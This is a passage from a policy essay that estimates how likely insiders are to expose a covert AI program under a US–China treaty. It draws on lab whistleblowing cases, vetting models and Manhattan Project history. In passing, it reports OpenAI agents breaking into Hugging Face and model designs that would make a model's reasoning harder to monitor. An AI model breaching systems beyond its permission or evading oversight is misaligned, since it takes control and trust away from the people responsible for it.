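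The rules' stated purpose is to stop technology leaking to rivals, but they would also hinder a whistleblower. Colonel Chang Hsien-yi's wife and children had already left Taiwan when the CIA brought him out. A Chinese researcher whose family needs permission for a short holiday would find it much harder to get them out first, and the request might attract attention.

The rules could also change who works in Chinese labs. The Straits Times suggests that engineers with global ambitions may have to choose between staying home and going abroad earlier in their careers. Those who leave may be the ones with the most foreign contacts and the least attachment to the state. The government would then have a more reliable domestic workforce without screening anyone, as well as a list of the researchers it considers most important.

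### Confidentiality agreements and legal protection

American lab employees can generally travel as they like, but they sign agreements that restrict what they can say. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and some feared losing equity they had already earned if they refused. It dropped the demand that month, after the news site Vox published leaked company documents. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) credits the change to the "Right to Warn" letter, but its signatories published it in June, so the leak seems a more likely cause.

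In July 2024 OpenAI employees complained about other terms to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. They alleged that OpenAI made staff give up rewards that Congress intended for whistleblowers and get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. Wilson and colleagues explain that the employees had to present the matter as a breach of securities rules because federal law then had no whistleblower protection written for AI employees, as it did for workers in aviation, nuclear power and food safety. Most other protections apply only when an employer has broken a specific law, and few laws restricted the development of dangerous AI.

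A California law in force since January 2026 fills part of the gap. It protects lab employees who work on catastrophic risks if they report serious dangers to the authorities or to certain people within the company, but it doesn't cover leaks to a newspaper. Federal trade-secret law is similarly limited, giving immunity to someone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to an American official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime, or in a sealed court filing. An engineer who sent the same secret straight to an international verifier apparently wouldn't be immune.

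Employees may also misunderstand the protections they do have. In an anonymous survey quoted by Wilson and colleagues, one respondent believed that reporting to the government would have breached his confidentiality agreement. Another thought that going anonymously to journalists might work best for urgent concerns.

### Five kinds of disclosure

Much of what the press calls whistleblowing at AI labs reveals no secret. The table separates statements of opinion from releases of confidential information.

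| Kind | Example | What outsiders learned |
|---|---|---|
| Public resignation | Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic, September 2026 | His opinion of the risks |
| Open letter | "Right to Warn", June 2024 | That staff felt unable to voice concerns |
| Complaint to a regulator | Complaint about OpenAI's agreements, July 2024 | The alleged terms of the agreements |
| Unauthorised leak to the press | Accounts of an OpenAI staff meeting, September 2026 | What managers had told employees |
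| Exposure of a concealed project | Report on new OpenAI model designs, 2026 (a doubtful case) | A technical direction OpenAI had apparently not announced |

Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Business Day's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about dangers of AI development* (2026). Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Mint's *Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon quits over AI safety* reports that two more researchers, who had recently left Anthropic and Google DeepMind, voiced similar concerns that week. Barrett's *AI safety shake-up* (2026) describes how safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had also resigned publicly in February. A verifier could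 learn from such statements that staff were worried, but not the location of a hidden data centre.

Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies signed the "Right to Warn" letter. They wrote that confidentiality agreements blocked them from voicing concerns except to the companies that might be failing to address them. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees signed a letter that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed. They were openly advocating a policy with their employers' approval, so they had not disclosed anything.

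Leaks are harder to attribute. Mint, citing a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, says OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff at a meeting that the company might slow down. Employees may have talked without permission, or an executive may have wanted the news to get out. Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* discusses a leaked federal AI bill that Anthropic had drafted. Anthropic had been showing the draft to others, so the leaker may not have worked there.

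The closest case to the exposure of a concealed project is an article in the technology publication The Information about new OpenAI model designs. These designs would reportedly make it harder for humans to monitor a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. No law or treaty prohibited the work, and OpenAI was publicly known. But if an insider exposed the work, that person revealed a specific line of research that many safety researchers consider dangerous.

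### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the beginning of October 2026. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Korbak said his managers told him he was fired because of how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate how a group of its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak was the main technical contact and wrote that "talking to METR was my job".

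The three published a letter saying they had acted within the company's working norms. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they also denied being The Information's source and said they had coordinated their outside communication with board members and senior executives. OpenAI replied that its investigation had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" and that the dismissals were not about raising safety concerns. Its statement, printed in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, does not specify what the researchers shared.

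Without those details, outsiders cannot tell whether the three made an unauthorised disclosure. The dispute is relevant to a treaty because METR, like a verifier, was an outside body that the company had admitted, and staff had to decide how much to tell it. The researchers say that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If so, an inspected organisation could weaken cooperation with a verifier by punishing a few people for how they talked to it, without forbidding anyone to talk.

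### Estimating the annual rate

This estimate covers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the year to 9 October 2026. It counts the people who disclosed, including those who had recently left, and treats each leak from an unknown source as one person. It excludes the letter that the companies endorsed.

The broadest count, which includes any public dissent, covers at least ten people: two who resigned in February, Coxon, the two colleagues who agreed with him, the two other researchers who spoke that week, and the three whom OpenAI dismissed. There were also between one and four press leaks, which brings the total to 11 to 14 people. The most likely leak is The Information's article, and the other possible ones are the account of Altman's meeting, the *Journal*'s report on the dismissals and the text of Anthropic's bill.

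The count falls to between one and seven if it includes only people who released confidential information without authorisation. The three dismissed researchers are included only in the higher figure. At most one person in the count exposed a project that the lab had kept secret.

No official headcount covers all three labs on the same basis, so the table uses an assumed combined workforce of 10,000 to 20,000 people, averaged over the year. The lower rate in each row is the lower count divided by the larger workforce.

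| What counts | People | Rate per million person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Any public dissent or leak | 11–14 | 550–1,400 |
| Unauthorised release of confidential information | 1–7 | 50–700 |
| Exposure of a project the lab had kept to itself | 0–1 | 0–100 |
| Exposure of a hidden, forbidden project | 0 | Cannot be calculated |

For a program with 1,000 person-years, the rates in the first row would give a 42 to 75 percent chance of at least one event, and those in the third row at most about 10 percent. Counting the 1,100 signatories would change the results far more, multiplying the first-row rates by roughly 80 to 100 if they all worked at these labs.

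The last row has no rate because no treaty forbids any AI project, so presumably no employee knew of a forbidden one. Zero disclosures among 20,000 employees is therefore not evidence that lab staff keep such secrets well.

The figures in the first two rows are probably too low, because they include only cases that reached the press and do not come from a systematic search. If Harris and Harris are right that leaks are extremely common, the true number could be many times larger. If 1 percent of employees told an outsider something confidential each year, the rate would be 10,000 per million, about 14 times the high end of the range in the second row. Most such leaks would be gossip about training runs, and few would come from people trying to stop anything.

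The third row has a different problem, because most employees may not have known about the new model designs. If 500 people had known for a year and one of them talked, the rate among those who knew would be 2,000 per million, with a conventional 95 percent interval of about 50 to 11,000. But this figure has the same bias as Grimes's estimate, because the project is known only because someone disclosed it.

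### Civil penalties and prison

Lab employees who speak publicly usually risk dismissal, a lawsuit, lost equity and a damaged career. Stealing trade secrets is a crime under American law, but prosecutors have tended to charge people who take technology to a competitor or a foreign company, not critics of their employer. In a covert AI program, the work would be classified, and an insider who described it to a foreign verifier could expect years in prison.

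The lab record cannot show how many employees would still disclose secrets if they risked prison. Suppose that 20 of 10,000 employees reveal secrets in a year, with dismissal as the worst likely penalty. If they had faced ten years in prison, perhaps 18 of them would still have done it, a rate of 1,800 per million, or perhaps only one, a rate of 100 per million. Both rates are compatible with the same lab data, because nobody has observed these employees under the heavier penalty.

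Lab employees can also object publicly without disclosing secrets. Coxon could resign, explain why to millions of people and keep the details of Anthropic's research to himself. Wiblin argues that public objections influence AI companies partly because the companies fear losing staff they need. In a covert program, even a resignation statement would reveal that the program existed. Some people who would have protested openly at a lab would therefore leave such a program silently, while others might disclose secrets because they had no lawful way to protest.

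An insider in a covert program could also have a stronger motive to disclose. Most of the work that worries lab employees is legal, whereas a knowing insider would have learned that his government was breaking a treaty meant to prevent a catastrophe. That would tend to raise the disclosure rate while the threat of prison lowered it, and the lab figures don't show which effect would be larger.

Lab employees with security clearances allow the closest thing to a direct comparison, because they face penalties for disclosing both company secrets and classified information. A lab and its government could compare how often these employees disclosed each kind, but if the group is small, there might not be a single disclosure for years.

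## How selective could a covert AI program afford to be?

A covert AI program could reject most candidates only if enough of the rest could do the work. It would need people who are able, willing and, in the state's judgement, safe, and it could not advertise for them.

### Researchers, teams and suppliers

Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier AI development. The low end covers the technical staff of the leading companies. Counting every software engineer and every employee of an AI chip company would raise the figure to tens of millions, but few of these people have the skills to improve the best models.

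A treaty would shrink the willing part of this pool. Scher expects total effort to fall to 1 to 10 percent of its earlier level if frontier research became a crime, though he calls the figure speculative. That estimate fits ordinary researchers and companies better than a state program, since a government could promise not to prosecute its own recruits. Some of the people it approached would have lost their jobs because of the treaty, and those who resented this would probably be the easiest to recruit and among the least likely to report a breach.

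The number of names in a paper on a published model gives a rough idea of how many people a project needs. Baker and colleagues counted the names in three such papers.

| Model | Core contributors | All named contributors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 85 | 287 |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 222 | 529 |
| Gemini (Google DeepMind) | 712 | 1,254 |

These models date from 2023 and 2024, and later counts vary even more. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 lists more than 3,000 people, while the Chinese company DeepSeek listed about 200 for its V3 model in December 2024. Labs differ in whom they count as a contributor, and many of the people they credit work on features that a covert program could do without. DeepSeek's list is probably the best guide to the size of a team that has limited chips and no interest in crediting people widely.

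Baker and colleagues note that these lists probably omit the developers' product teams and the data-centre crews and suppliers mentioned earlier. The GPT-4 figure also excludes Microsoft, which provided the computers. Scher and colleagues add the technicians who keep the machines cool.

Secrecy can make this outer group larger. If a state obtained its chips on the black market, it would depend on smugglers who had no security clearance. If it hid a data centre underwater, it might need help from one of the few companies that have built one. A person with experience in hardware manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many people at a chipmaker would normally know about a change to an existing design, because such a change needs several layers of approval.

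Most suppliers would not know they were supplying a covert AI program. A smuggler knows that the chips are illegal, but he may not know who will use them or why. The state can reserve its strictest selection for the researchers and the officials who direct them and rely on cover stories for everyone else.

### The American and Chinese pools

The United States normally grants security clearances only to citizens. A foreigner with a rare skill can sometimes get limited access, but not to Top Secret material. Immigrants can become citizens, usually after five years as permanent residents, though an adjudicator may still worry about their relatives abroad.

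This rules out much of the talent that American labs rely on. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* cites an estimate that nearly half of top-tier AI researchers come from China. The estimate is based on where researchers took their first degree and includes people working outside the United States, so it does not give the Chinese share of American labs' staff. The article also says the government might never complete background checks on a large fraction of the people it would want to hire.

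A covert AI program's recruits might have to wait months for a clearance, as other applicants do. The program could avoid the delay by starting with people who already hold clearances, such as staff at the nuclear weapons laboratories, but few of them have trained a frontier model.

Working conditions would put off others. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would go to a startup instead. They would have less reason to leave if a treaty banned startups from doing the same research. Harris and Harris doubt that existing labs can adopt the necessary security culture, for both economic and cultural reasons. If they are right, a government could not simply classify a lab and keep its staff.

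The government might not need to clear everyone to the same standard. Sella Nevo, who led a RAND report on protecting AI models, told AI Frontiers that the strictest measures would apply only to small groups working directly on frontier models. In a covert program, foreign-born researchers could do lawful work at an ordinary lab, unaware that a few cleared citizens were carrying the results into a secret one.

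China has less trouble with citizenship requirements because its labs employ mostly Chinese nationals. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford University found in 2025 that more than half of the researchers who wrote DeepSeek's papers had studied and worked only in China. The state already has a list of leading AI staff, since it requires them to get approval before travelling abroad.

The Chinese government has steeply increased its recruitment of AI scientists in the United States, according to a report described by George Washington University. People who have worked at the best American labs may be the most useful recruits, but a political reviewer would have reason to distrust them because they have lived abroad and have foreign friends. China's pool of candidates is easier to search than America's, but China faces a similar conflict between skill and apparent loyalty.

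### Trading ability for loyalty

If W people are able and willing to join and the team has T places, the largest share of candidates the state can reject is

1 − T/W

Suppose 10,000 people in the United States have the right skills, half are citizens, and a tenth of those citizens would join. That leaves 500 candidates. The table applies the earlier bell-curve model of screening to three team sizes, assuming the state ranks all 500 by how safe they seem and picks from the top.

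| Team size | Share rejected | Change in disclosure rate if correlation is 0.15 | Change if correlation is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | 10% | −13% | −32% |
| 250 | 50% | −39% | −71% |
| 50 | 90% | −65% | −92% |

These correlations are only illustrations. A large pool of candidates makes a weak test much more useful, but only if the test predicts disclosure at least slightly. If the true correlation is close to zero for people who would disclose from conscience, rejecting 90 percent of candidates would barely lower their share of the team.

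If ability and loyalty are unrelated, choosing only by loyalty would also leave the program with a team of average ability. The state can do better by first keeping the more able half of the 500 candidates and then choosing the 50 safest of them. The team's average ability would be about 0.8 standard deviations above the average for all candidates. At a correlation of 0.3, the disclosure rate would still fall by 87 percent, compared with 92 percent if the state ignored ability. The trade-off is therefore fairly mild for a small team drawn from a large pool.

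Strict vetting does much more harm when a program depends on one particular person. Averages don't show this because they count researchers as interchangeable. A state with only three people who know how to run a very large training job may have to take all three, whatever their security files contain.

### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project faced that problem several times. AI Frontiers puts the project's peak workforce at nearly 129,000. Most did not know what they were making, but the scientists who designed the bomb at Los Alamos, New Mexico, had to.

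Their director was J. Robert Oppenheimer. His wife, his brother and a former fiancée had all belonged to the Communist Party, and army security officers wanted him removed. In July 1943 General Leslie Groves, who ran the whole project, ordered them to clear him anyway. "He is absolutely essential to the project," Groves wrote. Historians have found no good evidence that Oppenheimer ever passed secrets to the Soviet Union, so removing him would have deprived the project of its director and probably prevented no espionage. Groves had applied a looser standard during the war because he needed Oppenheimer, and in 1954 he told a government hearing that he would not clear him under the law then in force.

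Klaus Fuchs, a communist refugee from Germany, joined the Manhattan Project through Britain. When Britain began its own atomic work, radar research had already taken many of its physicists, and refugees filled some of the gaps. British security officers had an old report that Fuchs was a communist, but they accepted the risk. He was already giving information to the Soviet Union when he arrived in the United States in December 1943. The Americans relied on British assurances about him instead of investigating him themselves, and he later gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb.

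Theodore Hall was an 18-year-old Harvard physicist when he arrived at Los Alamos in early 1944, so investigators had almost no adult life to examine. That October, on leave in New York, he offered information to the Soviet Union. He later said he had feared what the United States might do if no other country had the bomb. His stated motive was closer to a whistleblower's than to a paid spy's, and a check on debts or past misconduct would not have revealed it.

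Joseph Rotblat objected too, but kept the secret. He was a Polish physicist on the British team who had joined because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first. The project normally required foreign scientists to take British or American citizenship, but waived the rule for him. In late 1944 he learned that Germany had given up its effort, and he asked to leave. Security officers suspected him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union. He rebutted the accusation, agreed not to tell his colleagues his real reason for leaving, and returned to Britain. He began speaking publicly about the danger of nuclear weapons only after the United States had used them.

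A strict political filter would have excluded Oppenheimer and probably Fuchs. It might have missed Hall, and the suspicion that fell on Rotblat was wrong. Four famous cases can't establish an error rate, but they show how a hurried program came to accept people whom its own security staff would have refused. Groves also had an advantage that a covert AI program might lack, because the country was at war and many scientists thought the work was necessary. Rotblat left when he stopped thinking so. A researcher who joined a covert program because his government said a rival was cheating might also leave if he learned that the rival wasn't.

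### People who refuse

Every researcher who turns the program down becomes an outsider who knows something about it. A program that needs 200 people will leave 200 such outsiders if half of those it approaches accept, and 800 if one in five accepts. These outsiders have signed fewer secrecy agreements than employees, and nobody monitors them at work.

If candidates are screened after they are approached, stricter selection leaves more rejected people who might disclose the program. A state that interviews 500 willing candidates and keeps 50 has 450 disappointed people to worry about. Screening people from records and approaching only those who pass would be safer, which favours a government that keeps detailed files on its citizens. The United States usually investigates people who have applied for a job and consented to the inquiry, so an American program would have to change its normal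 procedure or disguise the job.

How much a candidate learns before refusing an offer depends on how the recruiter presents it. A recruiter could offer "classified computing work", which many lawful programs also need, and reveal the purpose much later. Someone who turned down that offer could tell a verifier very little. But a vague offer is less likely to attract leading researchers, who will want to know what they would work on and how many chips they would have.

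People who refuse also often stay silent. Lise Meitner, who had helped to explain nuclear fission, declined an invitation to join the British team at Los Alamos, and there is no sign that she revealed the project. In early 1943 a friend told Oppenheimer about a way to pass information to Soviet scientists. Oppenheimer rejected the idea. Although he had a clear duty to report the approach, he did not mention it to security officers until August and withheld the friend's name until December. By contrast, a researcher who rejects an offer from his own government would have no established habit of reporting to a foreign verifier.

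Recruitment can reveal a program even when nobody talks. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. AI researchers publish and post so much that outsiders would notice if 50 well-known ones suddenly stopped. The state could choose obscure people instead, but it would lose talent. It could also let its recruits keep publishing harmless work, but that would slow the program.

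Scher suggests that a verifier could make recruitment harder by running stings, in which investigators pose as recruiters for a covert project to catch researchers who are willing to join. If stings were common, researchers who received a real offer could not be sure it was genuine, and might report it to protect themselves. A government could run stings most easily on its own soil, but a state that was cheating would have no interest in doing so. If a rival ran them there, the host would treat them as espionage.

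Scher also proposes that national leaders publicly declare it a serious offence to join a covert project, even on a superior's orders. He cites a 1973 directive in which CIA director James Schlesinger ordered employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. Even if a leader made such a declaration insincerely, recruiters would have to explain to each candidate why the president had said the opposite in public, and every explanation would reveal more about the program.

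### What automation changes

Automation would let a state run a covert program with fewer people and choose each of them more strictly. In the example above, a program that shrank from 450 people to 50 would have a ninth as many insiders. At a correlation of 0.3, stricter selection would also cut the disclosure rate among them to about an eighth. Together, they would reduce expected disclosures by a factor of roughly 70. If screening cannot predict disclosures driven by conscience, those would fall only by a factor of nine.

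Shrinking a team from 450 people to 50 may cut the number of insiders who know the program's purpose by less than a factor of nine. The larger team can divide its work so that half its members never learn what the program is for. If all 50 members of the smaller team have to know, that number falls from 225 to 50, a factor of 4.5.

AI systems have not yet replaced the researchers. Scher wrote in 2026 that companies were working to automate their engineers' and researchers' jobs but that humans remained important, though he expected this to change substantially within several years. In 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group defines this as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.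 Writing software is only part of AI research, so such a company might still need people to decide which experiments to run.

Scher argues that once AI can do the rest of the research work, a covert program will need computing power but no human experts. The shortage of cleared researchers would then no longer matter. A state could staff the program with career officers and technicians it had watched for ten years, and would not have to accept a security risk to get a scientist it needed, as the Manhattan Project did with Oppenheimer. This would help the United States more than China, because American citizenship rules for clearances exclude so much of the talent the country now relies on.

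The leaders and data-centre maintenance crews mentioned earlier would remain, and Baker and colleagues expect that people may also still oversee the AI systems. A verifier would struggle to reach the leaders, who would know everything, and could more easily reach the maintenance crews, who would know less. A verifier who had planned to rely on worried researchers might therefore have to persuade a maintenance worker, such as an electrician, that the data centre matters.

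Baker and colleagues also raise the possibility of AI whistleblowers. A treaty could require developers to train automated engineers to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. A state could remove that training or never add it, but the people who made that choice would know why. The requirement would therefore leave a few human insiders who knew about the violation, even in a program that had automated almost everything else.

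### Hidden chips and long programs

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, describes how a covert program might fare under a verified deal between the United States and China. The scenario is a recommendation, not a forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, reports that the group expects the two governments to trace 98.5 percent of existing AI chips. A state that hid the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to develop AI that gave it a decisive advantage.

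The scenario's supplement on covert projects estimates, with 80 percent confidence, that China could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This assumes that China began diverting chips a year before the deal and did it competently. In one version of the scenario, the covert project has the equivalent of 500,000 H100 chips, or 0.25 percent of the roughly 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029.

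Other estimates are broadly similar. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a podcast about the scenario, say that about 99 percent of AI computing power is in large data centres that states could declare, and that a project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with open projects. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that the largest hidden cluster could contain at most about a million chips, and they think a state would struggle to hide even 100,000.

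A shortage of chips would affect secrecy mainly by making the program last longer. A team of 50 working for ten years adds up to 500 person-years, half as many as a team of 200 working for five. If five of the 50 leave at the end of each year and the state replaces them, the former members add another 225 person-years by the end of the decade. The program would also have to keep its people convinced for ten years, through changes of government and perhaps growing public alarm about AI. The longer duration could therefore offset much of the benefit of a small team.

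The scenario assumes that by 2040, better lie detectors and verification equipment will have made both governments very confident that no covert project exists. A state could use the same lie detectors to test its own recruits, but the tests would reveal only intentions the recruits already had.

In the online discussion of the scenario, one commenter guessed that espionage would have a better than 70 percent chance of uncovering a covert project under a stricter agreement, in which the great powers had destroyed their advanced chip factories. Another commenter wanted to restrict advanced AI knowledge to researchers with security clearances, whereas the AI Futures Project would require researchers to publish their ideas. Restricting knowledge might slow research everywhere, but it would also give each government a register of capable, already vetted researchers from which a covert program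 could recruit without approaching anyone else.

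## By how much would selection lower the chance of disclosure, and what would silence then mean?

Selection alone would probably lower the disclosure rate of a covert AI program by less than a factor of three. Secrecy rules and the threat of prison could lower it much further. In either case, five years without a disclosure would be weaker evidence that no program exists than a verifier might think.

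### A program with 300 insiders

Suppose that 300 people know what a covert program is for and that it runs for five years. They accumulate 1,500 person-years, and if they act independently at a constant rate, the chance of at least one disclosure is

1 − exp(−rate × insiders × years)

| Rate per million person-years | Basis | Expected disclosures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Assumed rate before selection | 1.5 | 78% |
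| 333 | Selection cuts it threefold | 0.5 | 39% |
| 230 | Historical state programs, without Iraq | 0.35 | 29% |
| 100 | Selection cuts it tenfold | 0.15 | 14% |
| 50 | Historical state programs, with Iraq | 0.075 | 7% |
| 4 | Grimes's lowest estimate | 0.006 | 0.6% |

The rate of 1,000 per million is an assumption, and the evidence supports a lower one for a program whose staff the state has already vetted and threatened with prison. The historical programs suggest a rate of 50 to 230, and the spies at Los Alamos suggest about 530. A reasonable working figure is 200, with a range of 50 to 500. That makes the chance of disclosure about 26 percent, with a range of 7 to 53 percent. These rates already include the effect of vetting.

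There is no better figure than the assumed rate of 1,000 per million for unselected people who know a forbidden secret. Estimates of unauthorised releases from commercial labs run from 50 to 700 per million, and up to about 2,000 if only a few hundred people knew the secret. The assumed rate falls within this range, so it can serve as a starting point before accounting for selection.

Grimes's lowest rate is a poor guide for a group this small. It makes 300 insiders look almost perfectly safe from exposure, since they would take about 565 years to reach an even chance of it. In *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, Grimes (2021) applied the rate to far larger groups, for which even a rate this low is enough to refute a conspiracy theory. He calculated that 52,765 employees of public health bodies would reach an even chance of exposing a faked pandemic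 in 171 weeks.

These percentages can be compared with the International Atomic Energy Agency's target for detecting a state's diversion of a significant amount of nuclear material, which *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) takes to be about 90 percent. Insiders alone would fall short of that target even at the assumed rate of 1,000. If insiders had a 78 percent chance of exposing the program, the verifier's other methods together would need a 55 percent chance of finding it to bring the total to 90 percent, assuming they worked independently of insiders. If insiders had only a 14 percent chance, the other methods would need an 88 percent chance.

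### The effect of selection alone

In the earlier example of an American program, 500 people were able and willing to join. To fill a team of 300, the program could reject at most 40 percent of them.

In the bell-curve model of screening, the chance of disclosure stays at 78 percent if the checks have no correlation with later disclosure. A correlation of 0.15, the figure from employers' records of ordinary misconduct, lowers the disclosure rate by a third and the chance to 63 percent. A correlation of 0.3 lowers the rate by 64 percent and the chance to 41 percent. If vetting slightly favours people who would object to a breach of the treaty, with a correlation of −0.1, the rate rises by about a fifth and the chance rises to 84 percent.

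Selection alone would therefore plausibly lower the chance of disclosure by anything from nothing to a factor of about three, and a factor of 1.5 seems a fair guess. Rejecting people who have publicly opposed advanced AI would have an effect of similar size, between 18 and 59 percent in the earlier illustrations. A tenfold reduction is possible in the model, but it requires a correlation of 0.3 and a state that can reject nine candidates in ten, which for a team of 300 means having 3,000 able and willing candidates.

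The guess of 1.5 is towards the low end because many of the likely disclosers in a forbidden AI program would act from conscience, which vetting detects poorly.

### Adding deterrence and compartmentation

If unselected people would disclose at a rate of 1,000 per million and the staff of real state programs disclose at 50 to 500 per million, selection and deterrence together reduce the rate by a factor of 2 to 20. At the working figure of 200 per million, the factor is 5. Selection might account for a factor of 1.5, which leaves a factor of about 3.3 for fear of punishment and anything else that keeps employees quiet.

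If compartmentation keeps between none and two thirds of the technical staff unaware of the secret, it lowers expected disclosures by a further factor of one to three, making the combined reduction a factor of 2 to 60. For a technical staff of 300 over five years, the chance of disclosure would be between about 2 and 53 percent. That range is too wide to be much use for planning, but narrowing it would require a measurement that nobody has made.

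Comparing a state program with a commercial lab does not separate the effect of selection from that of the threat of prison. Suppose a lab's staff disclosed at a rate of 1,000 per million and a state program's at 200. Selection could explain the whole fivefold gap, the threat of prison could explain all of it, or each could contribute a factor of about 2.2. Studying more labs and state programs would measure the gap more precisely but would not separate the two effects, because vetted staff and heavy penalties nearly always come together. If the researcher counts all employees instead of only those who knew the secret, the gap also includes the effect of compartmentation.

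To isolate the effect of selection, a researcher needs to compare people who differ in their vetting results but face the same penalties. Contractors working on interim clearances come close. Some later fail the full investigation, including 165 of the people refused clearance in 2017, but until then they work under the same secrecy laws as colleagues who later pass. If those who later fail disclosed more often, that would be fairly direct evidence that vetting removes the right people. But at a rate of 1,000 disclosures per million people a year, 165 people would produce about one disclosure every six years, even if all of them kept their access that long.

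Belief in the work may also have kept people on the wartime atomic bomb project silent, a reason that a comparison with a lab would miss. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014), the project's official history attributed security mainly to patriotism, loyalty to the soldiers and an understanding of why secrecy mattered, rather than to the threat of punishment. Security officers usually reprimanded an employee who broke the rules, reminded him of the Espionage Act and told him not to do it again. The project's own managers wrote that history and had reason to praise their workforce. If the history is right, though, some of the factor of 3.3 comes from belief in the work, which a government can encourage but can also lose.

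### Headcount, screening and rejection rates

The table's base case is the program with 300 insiders, a starting rate of 1,000 per million, a correlation of 0.15 and 40 percent of candidates rejected, which gives a 63 percent chance of disclosure. Each row changes one quantity and holds the others fixed.

| Quantity changed | Range | Chance of at least one disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing insiders | 50 to 1,000 | 15% to 96% |
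| Starting rate per million | 100 to 2,000 | 10% to 86% |
| Correlation between screening and disclosure | 0.3 to 0 | 41% to 78% |
| Share of candidates rejected | 90% to 1% | 41% to 77% |

Headcount matters most among the things a state can control, and its effect is the most certain because it does not depend on how well the checks work. The starting rate matters almost as much, but neither the state nor the verifier can observe it.

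Stricter rejection lowers the chance of disclosure more when the test is better at predicting who would disclose. Rejecting 90 percent of candidates lowers the chance to 41 percent if the test's correlation with disclosure is 0.15, and to about 11 percent if it is 0.3.

A smaller team also allows stricter selection. With 50 insiders chosen from the same 500 candidates, the chance of disclosure falls from 15 to about 8 percent. A verifier who wants to know how likely insiders are to disclose should therefore try to estimate the size of the team before assessing the quality of its vetting. How far AI has automated research would be useful evidence of that size.

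### When insiders share the same doubts

The formula assumes that insiders decide independently. People who work in the same building, hear the same briefings and see the same results are unlikely to do so.

Consider a program where the staff will probably go on believing that the work is necessary, but where there is a 20 percent chance that something shatters that belief. The model they are building might do something frightening, or they might discover that the rival was never cheating. If they stay convinced, the expected number of disclosures over five years is 0.25. If they lose faith, it is 6.5. The average is still 1.5, as in the first example, but the chance of at least one disclosure is only 38 percent instead of 78:

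0.8 × (1 − e^−0.25) + 0.2 × (1 − e^−6.5) ≈ 0.38

Most of the time nobody speaks, but occasionally several people do, and the average number of disclosures does not show this difference. Whenever a shared influence of this kind makes the expected number of disclosures vary while its average stays the same, the chance of at least one disclosure falls. A sixth or seventh disclosure raises the average but gives the verifier little new information after the first.

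One resignation may embolden colleagues to speak, as perhaps happened in September 2026, when four other researchers voiced concerns in the same week as Jacob Coxon. If people only copy a disclosure that has already happened, they do not affect the chance of the first one. But counting every person who spoke in such a cluster would inflate the estimated rate of disclosure and make a silent program look less likely than it is.

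Shared beliefs kept most of the atomic bomb project's staff quiet, but *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* finds that the spies were also mostly motivated by ideology. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall gave Moscow information from the same laboratory without knowing about each other. A security office that treated each as an isolated case would have missed the common cause, sympathy for the Soviet Union among some scientists of that generation. Fear of superintelligence could similarly lead AI researchers to disclose secrets, and it is far more widespread in their profession than communism was among physicists.

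A state can reduce this danger by choosing people who hold different views for different reasons, but it is more likely to choose people who agree with its official justification. Such a team is quieter while the justification is convincing, but its members would all stop believing it at once if it collapsed.

### Five years of silence

Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a country has a covert program. Five years pass and no insider discloses one. The verifier can update its estimate with Bayes' rule, which weighs how likely silence would be with a program and without one. If p is the initial probability and d is the chance that an existing program would have produced a disclosure, then

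probability of a program after silence = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

| Chance of disclosure if a program exists | Probability of a program after five silent years |
|---|---|
| 78% | 5% |
| 39% | 13% |
| 26% | 16% |
| 14% | 18% |
| 0.6% | 19.9% |

Silence is good evidence against the existence of a secret program if disclosure was likely, but barely changes the verifier's estimate if disclosure was unlikely. If the insiders share their doubts, as in the example with a 38 percent chance of disclosure, silence lowers the probability that a program exists only to about 13 percent, even though the average disclosure rate is the same as in the table's first row.

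The initial 20 percent is a judgement. A verifier who starts at 50 percent ends at 18 percent in the first row and 46 percent in the fourth. Expert opinion will not settle which starting figure to use. In *Additional research for Plan A*, a member of the AI Futures Project writes that people on the team had different intuitions about covert projects and still have "substantial uncertainty" about them, despite modelling the problem in detail.

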